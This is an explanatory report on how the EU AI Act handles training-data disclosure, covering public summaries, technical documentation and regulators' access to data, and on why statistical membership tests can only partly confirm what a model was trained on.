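# Training-data evidence under the EU AI Act and the limits of membership tests

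## The law, the test and the question that joins them

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. It requires providers, the companies or bodies that develop an AI model or system and put it on the market under their own name, to describe the data their models learn from, keep documents about it and in some cases let regulators inspect it. A membership test, a method from computer security and privacy research, is a statistical procedure that infers from how a finished model behaves whether a given text, image or record was in its training data. Such a test becomes relevant to the Act when someone doubts a provider's documents and wants to check them against the model itself.

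Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, describe one such situation, in which a model's owner may have to show that particular records, such as those of a minority group, went into training to support a claim of fairness or legal compliance. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. An auditor suspects that the software serves an ethnic minority badly because the company trained it on too few of that group's records. The company replies that it trained on 2,000 of them, and offers as proof a membership test that marks them as training data.

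Mangaokar and colleagues give this use as a motivation for their work but don't describe an audit in which it happened. For support they cite *Artificial intelligence bias auditing* (Lacmanovic and Skare, 2025), which compares bias audits under US and EU law. No article of the Act expressly requires a provider to prove, record by record, what it trained on. The question arises indirectly, because the Act requires providers in sensitive fields to look for bias in their data and correct it, and a provider that says it has done so may have to give evidence. Handing over the records is only part of that evidence, since they don't show that the provider trained this model on them.

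In this case, the provider also wants a positive result and benefits from a false positive, whereas in a copyright dispute the rightsholder wants a positive result and a false positive hurts the provider.

### Models, systems and who supervises them

Article 3 of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines training data as "data used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters". Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts until the model's outputs fit the examples. The Act separately defines validation data, which developers use to tune the settings that training does not learn, and testing data, which they use to check the result independently before sale. So if the hiring company held back its minority applicants' records to measure how well the software worked, those records are not training data.

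A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. Large language models are the familiar example. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Commission's answers to frequent questions add that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system.

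Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists as high-risk CV-sorting software, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, exam scoring, and safety components of products such as those for robot-assisted surgery. A CV-sorter may therefore be a high-risk system that contains another company's general-purpose model.

The two kinds of provider also have different duties. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider of a high-risk system must keep technical documentation and have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting bias. The minority-records case therefore falls mainly under the high-risk rules, but the duty to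 tell the public about training content applies to providers of general-purpose models.

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office. National market surveillance authorities normally supervise high-risk systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gave the AI Office exclusive charge of some systems. These are systems developed by the same company or group as their underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The same-developer rule has exceptions, including regulated products, critical infrastructure and certain systems of banks and police forces. For example, a national authority supervises a CV-sorter that a start-up builds on a licensed model, but the AI Office supervises the same product if the model's own developer sells it.

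The term "transparency" regularly causes confusion because in the Act it often refers to Article 50. Under that article, providers must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them. Deployers, the businesses that use AI systems, must disclose deepfakes. These duties don't concern training data, so a company can label every output correctly without having any record of what it trained on.

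### The timetable

The dates below follow the Act as amended, so they differ from those in much of the guidance still in circulation. For example, a version of the European Commission's FAQ written when the amendment was still a proposal gives 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 for the high-risk rules, both of which are now out of date.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, for models that reach the market from this date on |
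| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025, including their public summaries |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III), such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for systems that are high-risk because they are, or are safety parts of, regulated products (Annex I) |

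The original Act set the one-year gap between the start of the duties for general-purpose models and their enforcement. Article 113, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces in its amended form, applied the chapter on these models from August 2025 but delayed Article 101, which covers fines for their providers. Those fines can now reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission has described technical dialogue with providers as its first tool of choice for assessing compliance, so early enforcement may involve more correspondence than fines. The 2027 deadline for older models comes from Article 111, as given in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

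The 2026 amendment, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the high-risk dates. Parliament and Council adopted it on 8 July and it took effect on 27 July. According to its recitals, the dates were changed because the technical standards were late, many member states had not set up their authorities, and compliance was costing more than the legislators had expected. The Commission had proposed to start the transition period once standards were ready, with a maximum delay of 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I. The legislators replaced that mechanism with fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. Those dates match the maximum delays the Commission had proposed. The legislators did not defer the duties on general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* states.

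The high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market when they take effect only if the provider significantly changes its design afterwards. Under Recital 39 of the EU amendment, the date of the first unit counts for every later unit of the same type and model. Hiring software that a company first sells in November 2027 and never redesigns may therefore never be subject to these duties. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. An auditor who examines hiring software in December 2026 cannot yet rely on the high-risk duties, though discrimination and data protection law already applies.

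Among other changes, the amendment also banned "nudification" tools and softened the duty to train staff. The important addition for training data is Article 4a, which lets providers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The Commission had wanted to require only that the processing be necessary, but Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that Parliament and Council restored the stricter test. Article 4a already applies, so that providers can prepare before the high-risk duties begin.

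It comes with conditions that affect the opening case. The provider may not let other parties, which on a plain reading include a private auditor, have access to the sensitive data. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. So a company that behaved well in 2027 may be unable to show in 2029 which of its training records belonged to the minority. A membership test does not solve this, because the tester needs the record to run it.

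### Members, tests and error rates

An item is a *member* if it was in a model's training data and a *non-member* if it was not. A membership test computes a score for the item from the model's behaviour, usually from how well the model predicts it. The tester starts from the *null hypothesis* that the item is a non-member, and rejects that hypothesis and calls the item a member only if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

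Two rates describe how accurate such a test is. Suppose it is run on 1,000 applicants' records whose status is undisputed, 500 members and 500 non-members, and it marks 300 of the members and 25 of the non-members as members. Its *true-positive rate*, the share of members it correctly calls members, is 300/500, or 60%. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of non-members it wrongly calls members, is 25/500, or 5%. Neither rate means much without the other, because a test that calls every record a member has a true-positive rate of 100% but also a false-positive rate of 100%.

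If the test marks 100 of the company's 2,000 minority records, that is not evidence that the company trained on them, because the test would mark 5% of them, or 100, even if the company had trained on none. If it had trained on all of them, the test should have marked about 1,200. Both figures rest on the large assumption that the rates measured on the first 1,000 records also hold for these 2,000.

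Mangaokar and colleagues define the two rates more strictly, for one record at a time. Write T for the score, γ for the threshold, x for the record and D for the training data. Then

- true-positive rate = Pr(T ≥ γ | x in D)
- false-positive rate = Pr(T ≥ γ | x not in D)

where the probability runs over the training sets the provider might have drawn and the models it might have trained on them. The false-positive rate in this sense answers the question an auditor or judge really has: how often would this very record have scored this high if the provider had never used it? Counting errors over a pile of other records is only a stand-in for that.

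The test in the example is also better than many real ones. Mangaokar and colleagues further trained an open language model on a mixture of texts that included 500 known records (members) and held back another 500 (non-members). Given a random member and a random non-member, the five established tests they tried scored the member higher about 52 to 63 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing. These figures count only exact copies as members, and that definition is disputed. If a provider removes a novel from its data but keeps the online discussion of it, a test may still mark the novel as a member. Some researchers therefore propose counting close paraphrases as members too. A positive result would then mean only that the provider used the item or something close to it.

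Recital 76 of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists membership inference (the research term for these tests) as an example of a cyberattack on trained models. Under the recital, providers of high-risk systems should take suitable security measures against such attacks. A provider that does so makes its own model harder to test, so a low score may reflect good security and give the auditor little evidence about the training data.

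### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A membership test addresses the claim that the provider trained on a particular item. A high score supports that claim if the test has a low, well-measured false-positive rate. Rightsholders want to establish the claim against a provider, and the hiring company wants to establish it in its own favour.

A provider sued by a novelist would like to show that it did not train on the novel, but a low score does not prove this. In the example above, 200 of the 500 members scored below the threshold. Rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence of membership, but failing to reject it may only mean that the test is weak.

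A sceptical reader of a public summary wants to know whether its list of sources is complete. Testing the listed items cannot settle this, even if every one tests as a member, because a claim of completeness is about everything that is not on the list. A test could provide evidence against the claim by detecting an item from an unlisted source, but somebody would first have to guess which item to test.

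"This data made the model fair" is a claim about cause and effect. The hiring company could have trained its model on all 2,000 records and still be selling software that ranks minority applicants too low. The records might, for instance, include the decisions of past recruiters who rejected such applicants, in which case adding them would have strengthened the model's bias. To find out whether the software is fair, the auditor has to compare how it treats equally qualified applicants from different groups, which requires no knowledge of the training data.

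## Filling in and checking the public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, including a free and open-source one, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, following a template from the AI Office. Much of the provider's other documentation of its training data goes only to regulators or to companies that build on its model.

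According to recital 107, the summary should help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest to enforce their rights under EU law. Because providers have trade secrets to protect, however, it should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), issued on 24 July 2025, turns the article and the recital into a form. The form covers every stage of training, from initial training on bulk data to fine-tuning and alignment. It does not cover documents that a finished model looks up while answering, unless the model also learns from them.

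### Filling in the form

The provider first identifies itself and the model and gives the date the model reached the EU market. It then ticks a size band for each modality, or type of data.

| Modality | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
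| Audio, and separately video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

The size bands are so wide that one model in the middle band for text may have trained on almost 10,000 times as many tokens (words or parts of words) as another in the same band. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard compared the published summaries and found that the size bands often group very different models together, while the questions about sources reveal real differences between providers.

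The provider also states when it last collected data and describes the languages covered. It has to describe other characteristics, such as the data's regional or demographic make-up, only if that information is readily available and describing it is relevant and practicable. The Commission expects these general descriptions to help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data is and, if necessary, take steps against discrimination.

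The longest part of the form concerns sources, and the required detail depends on the kind of source. For public datasets, meaning free collections that anyone can download, the provider must name and link each "large" one. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data the provider used for a given modality, measured after filtering. If a provider trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. The provider could then describe a collection of 250 billion tokens, enough for 2.5 million novels of 100,000 tokens each, in general terms without naming it. Under the 3% rule, no provider has to name more than 33 public datasets per modality. The provider may not split a dataset to get under the threshold.

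A provider that commercially licenses data from rightsholders or their representatives only has to say that it has such licences and which modalities they cover. The Commission reasons that the rightsholders already know, because they are parties to the contracts. This is more convincing for a publisher than for the writers whose books it licenses in bulk. The provider has to name private datasets from other third parties, such as data brokers, only if the public already knows of them, and can describe the rest in general terms.

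The form requires more detail about data that the provider scraped itself or had others scrape for it. The provider must name its crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), explain what they are for and how they treat paywalls and similar barriers, and give the period of collection. It must also describe the types of site scraped and list the domains from which it took the most content. Site owners can use a crawler's name to look for it in their server logs and block it. A visit in the logs doesn't show that the provider trained on what the crawler found.

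The provider states, yes or no, whether it trained on people's interactions with the model and whether it trained on data from its other products. If it used either kind of data, it describes the products it came from. For synthetic data, which is generated by other AI models, the provider names any general-purpose models on the market that it used and describes the others. Where necessary, it must also describe what those other models were trained on, so that it cannot hide a source by passing it through a second model. A final category covers all other data, such as books the provider scanned or examples it paid people to write.

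The last part of the form deals with opt-outs and illegal content. EU copyright law lets anyone with lawful access to a work use it for text and data mining, unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. The provider must describe how it finds and respects these reservations. One common signal is robots.txt, a file in which a site owner tells crawlers which parts of the site not to visit. The provider need only describe in general terms its filters for illegal content, which here includes child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works.

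The provider must publish the summary on its website and wherever it distributes the model, no later than the day the model reaches the EU market. If it trains the model further on data that changes the summary's content, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material. A company that modifies someone else's model heavily enough to become its provider has to describe only the data it added. If a model was on the market before August 2025 and its provider cannot recover some of the information with reasonable effort, the provider may leave gaps but must state and justify them.

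### What the provider may leave out

The provider does not have to list individual works. The European Commission considers that such a list would go beyond the "summary" that Article 53(1)(d) requires. The provider also does not have to disclose the exact mix of sources, for example that 40% of the text came from forums and 5% from newspapers.

The domain list is also partial. A provider has to list the top 10% of the domains it scraped and used, ranked by the amount of content it took from each. A small or medium-sized company lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

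Suppose a large provider and a small firm both scraped the same 200,000 domains. The large provider lists 10% of them, or 20,000. The small firm lists only 1,000, because its limit is 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A photographer's website ranks 150,000th in both collections, so neither list includes it, although both companies trained on her pictures. She can't tell from the lists whether either company scraped her site.

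If she keeps her pictures on a large hosting platform, the platform's domain may well be on both lists, but the entry covers everything on the platform, so she can't learn anything about her own pictures from it. The list covers only scraping by or for the provider. If the provider got her site from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, it belongs under public datasets, where the provider names the archive but not the sites in it.

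For domains not listed in the summary, the Commission recommends that providers voluntarily answer requests from rightsholders and others with a legitimate interest about whether they scraped a particular domain and used protected content from it for training. The photographer could write to both companies and name her site. The template does not require them to reply, and the Commission has set no deadline or form for an answer. A "yes" would apply to the domain without identifying which of her pictures the provider used. Asking would not affect her other legal remedies.

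### The first five summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading these summaries. It divides the template into 242 metrics, most of them small questions such as whether the provider has given its name, or its contact details. For each metric, an evaluator gives 1 for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partly sufficient one and 0 for an insufficient one, and important metrics have more weight. The results feed into a transparency score, which combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and a usefulness score, which combines accessibility and comprehension.

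A search in January 2026 found no public summaries by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. A wider search found four summaries from smaller organisations and a Microsoft file that resembled the template but did not carry the template's title.

| Document | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
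| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 "data summary" | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Most of the faults in the first four summaries were easy to fix. Hugging Face, for instance, had put information about synthetic data in the wrong field, and SpeakLeash had sent readers to outside papers for details of its public datasets. Microsoft's file was missing whole sections, and it answered a question about the use of public data by saying that Microsoft follows the laws on personal information.

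These scores measure how well a provider filled in the form. The evaluators worked from the published documents without the training data, so a provider could earn an A with a summary that was clear and complete but false. A provider could also earn a high grade while disclosing little. Bria AI states that it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little, so it could earn an A for usefulness without naming any licensors.

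*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), by the same three authors, argues that if small teams can produce a proper summary, well-funded laboratories can too. That is fair for most of the form, but the scorecards mark the usefulness of the scraped-data section as "not applicable" for both Apertus and SmolLM3, which suggests that neither provider had a list of domains to compile. The larger providers have since fallen short on that field.

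### Who has published since

In December 2025, four months after the duty to publish a summary began, the big providers offered at most a paragraph about their training data. The policy group Open Future collected these passages in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). OpenAI wrote one sentence for GPT-5, which mentioned public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users and human trainers.

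All six leading providers have published summaries for at least some models. Many of the first ones appeared shortly before enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, is dated 2 July, more than seven months after Gemini 3 came out. OpenAI dated its GPT-5.5 summary 29 July and its GPT-5.2 summary 30 July. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

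The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, keeps a running count of public summaries. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 as of 7 August. By early December the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, and the lab had graded 64 of them. MiniMax was the only Chinese provider on the list in August, but the list now also includes DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance.

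The best grades still go to small, open projects. One summary from the French company Pleias has an A+ for both transparency and usefulness. None of the six leading providers has received more than a C+ for transparency or a C for usefulness.

The table shows why by comparing two of their summaries, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

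| Field | What the provider must give | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | A name and link for each | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, plus unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Commercial licences | Yes or no | "Other", with a note about partnerships | Yes |
| Period of crawling | First and last month | About March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 |
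| Most-scraped domains | The top 10%, by name | Kinds of site | Kinds of site, and the endings .com, .org and .net |
| Models used to make synthetic data | Names of those on the market | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | Kinds of model |
| Other sources | A description | Data made by OpenAI and its vendors, partly with experienced professionals | "Acquired physical texts" |

Neither company names any websites in the domain field. Google filled in the same field for Gemma 4 with "educational, government, legal, and research sectors". In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had stated which specific sites it crawled. The template fairly clearly asks for individual sites, since it calls for names in the form "example.com" and suggests a downloadable file for the list.

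The entry for Common Crawl has a similar weakness. The AI Accountability Lab found that most providers that use Common Crawl do not name the version they used. The archive is published in dated versions, and anyone can look up which pages a version contains. If OpenAI or Anthropic named the version, the photographer could check whether her site was in it, though she still would not know whether its pages had passed the company's filters.

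The crawling period OpenAI reports begins more than two years before the company was founded, so the data presumably includes material that somebody else first collected, but OpenAI does not explain this. OpenAI also writes that its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules and other filters, so it is unclear which of these it used for this model. A hiring company that wants to know how well GPT-6 Astra's training data represents ethnic minorities will find only that the corpus is meant to have broad topical, geographic, linguistic and format coverage.

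It can also be hard to tell which models a summary covers. Several models may share one summary if its content is the same for all of them, but the provider has to specify which models those are. OpenAI applies its description of the types and quantities of data to GPT-6 Astra and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", without naming them. Google has a single document for the Gemini 3 Pro family, whereas Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models within a family. Partly for this reason, nobody knows exactly how many summaries are missing. The AI Accountability Lab counts 46, including those for GPT-5.6 Sol and several Gemini models, but calls its analysis preliminary. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, and Sol may not need its own if it is only a lightly modified version of Luna.

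A provider can improve its summary a good deal without revealing more about its data. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend using the template's exact title and structure, marking empty fields as not applicable, linking to the summary from the model's page, and keeping old versions available. They also point out that a provider must keep good records of its datasets to fill in the template well.

### Is the template itself too weak?

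Critics object to the template itself, however well providers fill it in. Open Future had proposed requiring precise figures on dataset size and composition, and in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* it complained that the AI Office had replaced them with broad ranges. The European Commission defends the ranges as part of a balance in which providers must give details where people need them to exercise their rights, but can otherwise protect commercially sensitive information about their sources and how they select and prepare their data.

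Open Future replies that complete summaries would give away no real secrets, because the major providers all train on roughly the same public data, as much as they can get, and would list nearly identical domains. Nobody can check this prediction until at least two large providers publish their lists. It is plausible for domain names, but it doesn't address the Commission's concern about the mix. Two companies may scrape the same sites but filter them differently or give them different weight in training, and a competitor could learn something from those differences. The trade-secret argument is therefore stronger for proportions than for domain names. It doesn't excuse the current gaps in the domain field, because the Commission had already weighed trade secrets when it decided to require the top 10%, and the template is mandatory.

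In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the more basic criticism that what transparency laws require companies to disclose does not match what the laws are meant to achieve. Descriptions of the data, such as those in the summary, can show that a provider used books or personal data in general. But a writer who wants to know whether the provider used her own book, or a person who wants to know about their own data, needs what Shen and colleagues call membership access. This would let them submit the book or data and get a yes or a no. According to the paper, no current policy requires such access.

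The Commission's voluntary mechanism comes closest, but it works by domain and depends on the provider's goodwill. Requiring more would probably take a change in the law, since the Act requires only a summary. Even with membership access, as Shen and colleagues note, somebody would need access to the training data to check that the provider's answers were true.

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a full list of a dataset's contents would leave out the reasons for including them. Outsiders do not know how the big laboratories' crawlers decide which pages to fetch first. Orr cites research showing that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. For someone worried about bias, those decisions may matter as much as the resulting list. The template does not require providers to describe them, though they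 could do so in its optional fields.

### What a correct summary proves

Even a complete and honest summary is still the provider's own public statement. A regulator or rightsholder can hold the provider to it, but it does not show that the model was trained on the named datasets and no others. An outsider is unlikely to find that out by questioning the model because, as Shen and colleagues explain, a model may have memorised a text without ever reproducing it, and the same text often appears in several sources.

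A membership test can add evidence, but only about the particular works tested. Suppose the photographer tests the large provider's model and gets a strong positive result for her pictures. This is evidence that the provider trained on them, but it does not show that the provider made a false statement, because her site ranked 150,000th and did not belong on the list.

A positive result can contradict the summary only if the provider has ruled something out. For example, the provider may have answered "no" to both questions about user data, while a test marks private conversations with its chatbot as members. Or it may have stated that it collected nothing after May 2026, while a test marks an article first published in July. Even then, the result contradicts only that one entry. The tester also has to rule out both a false positive and other explanations, such as that a user posted the conversation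 on a public forum and a crawler collected it there.

This favors vague answers. If a provider writes that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, or that its sources include educational and government sites, hardly any test result could prove it wrong, because the claim rules out almost nothing.

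## Preparing the file that regulators can demand

Besides reading the public summary, regulators can demand the technical documentation, a longer, unpublished file that most providers of general-purpose models must keep on each model. Providers of high-risk systems will have to keep one on each system. The provider of a general-purpose model only has to describe its data, but the data behind a high-risk system must also meet a quality standard.

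### The file on a general-purpose model

Article 53(1)(a) requires the provider to "draw up and keep up-to-date the technical documentation of the model" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The provider gives this documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request.

Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the file. For data, these include "the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies", the number of data points, their scope and main characteristics, and "how the data was obtained and selected", as quoted by Mishcon de Reya. Provenance is where the data came from, and curation is what the provider then did to it, such as removing spam. The provider must also describe how it checked for unsuitable sources and, where applicable, for identifiable biases.

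The file contains more than the public summary. A provider that ticks "1 billion to 10 trillion tokens" in its summary has to give the number in its file. But Annex XI does not require a list of works or even of domains. If the AI Office read the file with the photographer's complaint in mind, it would learn how the provider chose which sites to scrape and which images to discard, but probably not whether the provider kept her pictures.

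The annex also requires little on bias. Providers must describe their methods of detecting bias "where applicable", but the annex does not require the data to be representative.

Many providers use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to prepare the file. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the code's transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is only for those whose models pose systemic risk.

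The transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, which sets out the annex's requirements as fields to fill in. The provider ticks the kinds of source it used, such as web crawling, user data or private datasets from third parties. It also describes how it obtained and selected the data, how it had data labelled and which models it used to make synthetic data. The form marks each field for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Signatories also promise, beyond what Annex XI requires, to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release and to protect the records from unintended changes. Both promises matter if someone later disputes what the provider knew about its data at the time.

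A provider that signs the Code may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but the AI Office can still find the provider's file wrong or incomplete. According to the EU's 2026 amendment, such codes do not grant a presumption of conformity, the legal benefit that comes with following an official technical standard. A provider that does not sign must show compliance in some other adequate way.

Companies that build on the model receive a less detailed version of the file under Article 53(1)(b). The European Commission's *Annex 12* lists only the data's type, provenance and curation methods. If the hiring company builds its CV-sorter on a licensed model, it may learn that the model's developer used web pages and licensed books and removed duplicates. It has no right under this annex to know how much data the developer used, how the developer selected it or whether anyone checked it for bias.

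Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare either document, unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still publish a summary and have a copyright policy. So some of the small, open projects with the best public summaries have no Annex XI file for a regulator to demand.

### The copyright policy

Article 53(1)(c) requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the provider must identify and respect rightsholders' opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technology where needed.

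Signatories of the Code's copyright chapter make more specific promises. When crawling the web, they agree not to bypass paywalls or other technical barriers, to exclude sites that courts or public authorities in Europe have recognised as persistent large-scale infringers, and to follow robots.txt and other established machine-readable opt-outs. They also agree to take measures to prevent their models from unlawfully reproducing protected works, and to name a contact for rightsholders' complaints.

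A provider could support most of the crawling promises with its crawlers' settings and logs. However, the promises cover only crawlers that the provider runs itself or has others run for it. They do not cover a ready-made collection that somebody else scraped, although copyright law still applies to it. A provider can also have a sound policy and fail to follow it on a particular site, so the policy is weak evidence about any one work.

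### The file on a high-risk system

From December 2027, a company that sells new hiring software will face stricter data rules. Article 10, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to training, validation and testing data. It requires data governance practices that cover "data collection processes and the origin of data" and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. The practices must also cover labelling, cleaning, assumptions about what the data measure, and whether there is enough suitable data.

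The provider must examine the data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. It must take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases it finds. It must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance.

Under Article 10(3), the data sets themselves must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", judged by the system's intended purpose. They must have suitable statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the groups of people on whom the system will be used. Article 10(4) also requires them to reflect the setting in which the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. A CV-sorting system trained only on French applications may therefore fall short if the company sells it in Poland.

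Article 10 sets no minimum numbers. Suppose 2,000 of the hiring company's 80,000 training records (2.5%) came from the ethnic minority, while 8% of the people applying to its customers belong to that minority. The gap alone does not put the company in breach. It could argue that 2,000 records are enough for the model to learn from, and an authority could reply that they all came from one city or one kind of job. The company is in a much weaker position if it never made the comparison, because Article 10 requires it to examine the data whatever the result.

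Article 11 requires the provider to prepare the technical documentation before the system goes on sale, keep it up to date and write it "in such a way as to demonstrate" compliance. The provider therefore has to give evidence that its data meet the standard.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the file must contain. Where relevant, the file must include datasheets, which are structured descriptions of the training data sets. These give "information about their provenance, scope and main characteristics" and explain how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data. The file must also describe the test data and the metrics used to measure accuracy and "potentially discriminatory impacts", and include test logs, along with reports dated and signed by the responsible people. It must also state how accurate the system is for the specific groups on which it will be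 used.

Annex IV doesn't require anyone to sign the datasheets, so an auditor can find out who vouches for the test results but may have to ask who vouches for the description of the training data.

Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may use a simplified form that the Commission must produce. The form shortens the description but does not change the standard in Article 10.

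All of this concerns descriptions of data, which the provider must keep for ten years after it puts the system on the market. The Act sets no similar general period for the data sets themselves. An authority that requests the file in 2031 may find that the records it describes no longer exist, particularly if they were sensitive and Article 4a required the provider to delete them.

If the CV-sorter runs on another developer's general-purpose model, the company holds only its own training data. Article 10 does not state clearly how far its standard applies to the text that developer used. Annex IV requires the company to explain how it used and modified any pre-trained system. Under Article 25(4), it must also have a written agreement with the supplier on the information and technical access it needs to comply. The 2026 amendment made breaches of that duty punishable by fines and kept general-purpose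 models outside the exemption for open-source components. A supplier can still dispute how much information is "necessary".

### Who can look at the data

National market surveillance authorities have the strongest access. In the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, Article 74(12) gives them "full access" to the documentation and to "the training, validation and testing data sets" used to develop a high-risk system, as far as this is relevant and necessary for their tasks. An authority can look at the data remotely, so the provider may not have to send a copy. To see the source code, the authority must show that it needs the code to assess compliance and that the data and documents were not enough.

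With this access, an authority could count the hiring company's minority records, read a sample of them and compare their labels with those of other applicants. It could also find problems that the datasheet omits, for instance that past recruiters had rejected nearly all of the 2,000.

When an authority investigates a high-risk system and cannot obtain information about the underlying general-purpose model, it can send a reasoned request to the AI Office. *Article 75* then requires the AI Office to supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. The authority may still not receive the training data itself, because the AI Office can only pass on what it has or can obtain.

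Some products are also checked before sale by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity. Annex VII gives it full access to the training, validation and testing data sets where relevant and necessary. It can ask for further evidence or tests, and can run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. It may examine the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable means have failed. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

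Hiring software does not need review by a notified body, though such review would be a strong safeguard for job applicants. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may need a notified body. For the rest, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance, and nobody outside the company has to see the data unless an authority investigates. Notified bodies matter more for regulated products such as medical devices.

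For the systems it supervises, the AI Office has the same access as a market surveillance authority, and the European Union added further powers in Articles 75a to 75d. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy data, question staff and seal records. They can also order a company to retain data and documents, which partly makes up for the missing retention period if the order comes before the company deletes them.

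For general-purpose models, the AI Office can use Article 91 of the Act to request the documentation that providers must keep and any additional information it needs to judge whether they comply. It must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of the request. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, with access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets a program send inputs to the model and receive its outputs. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the provider to comply, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

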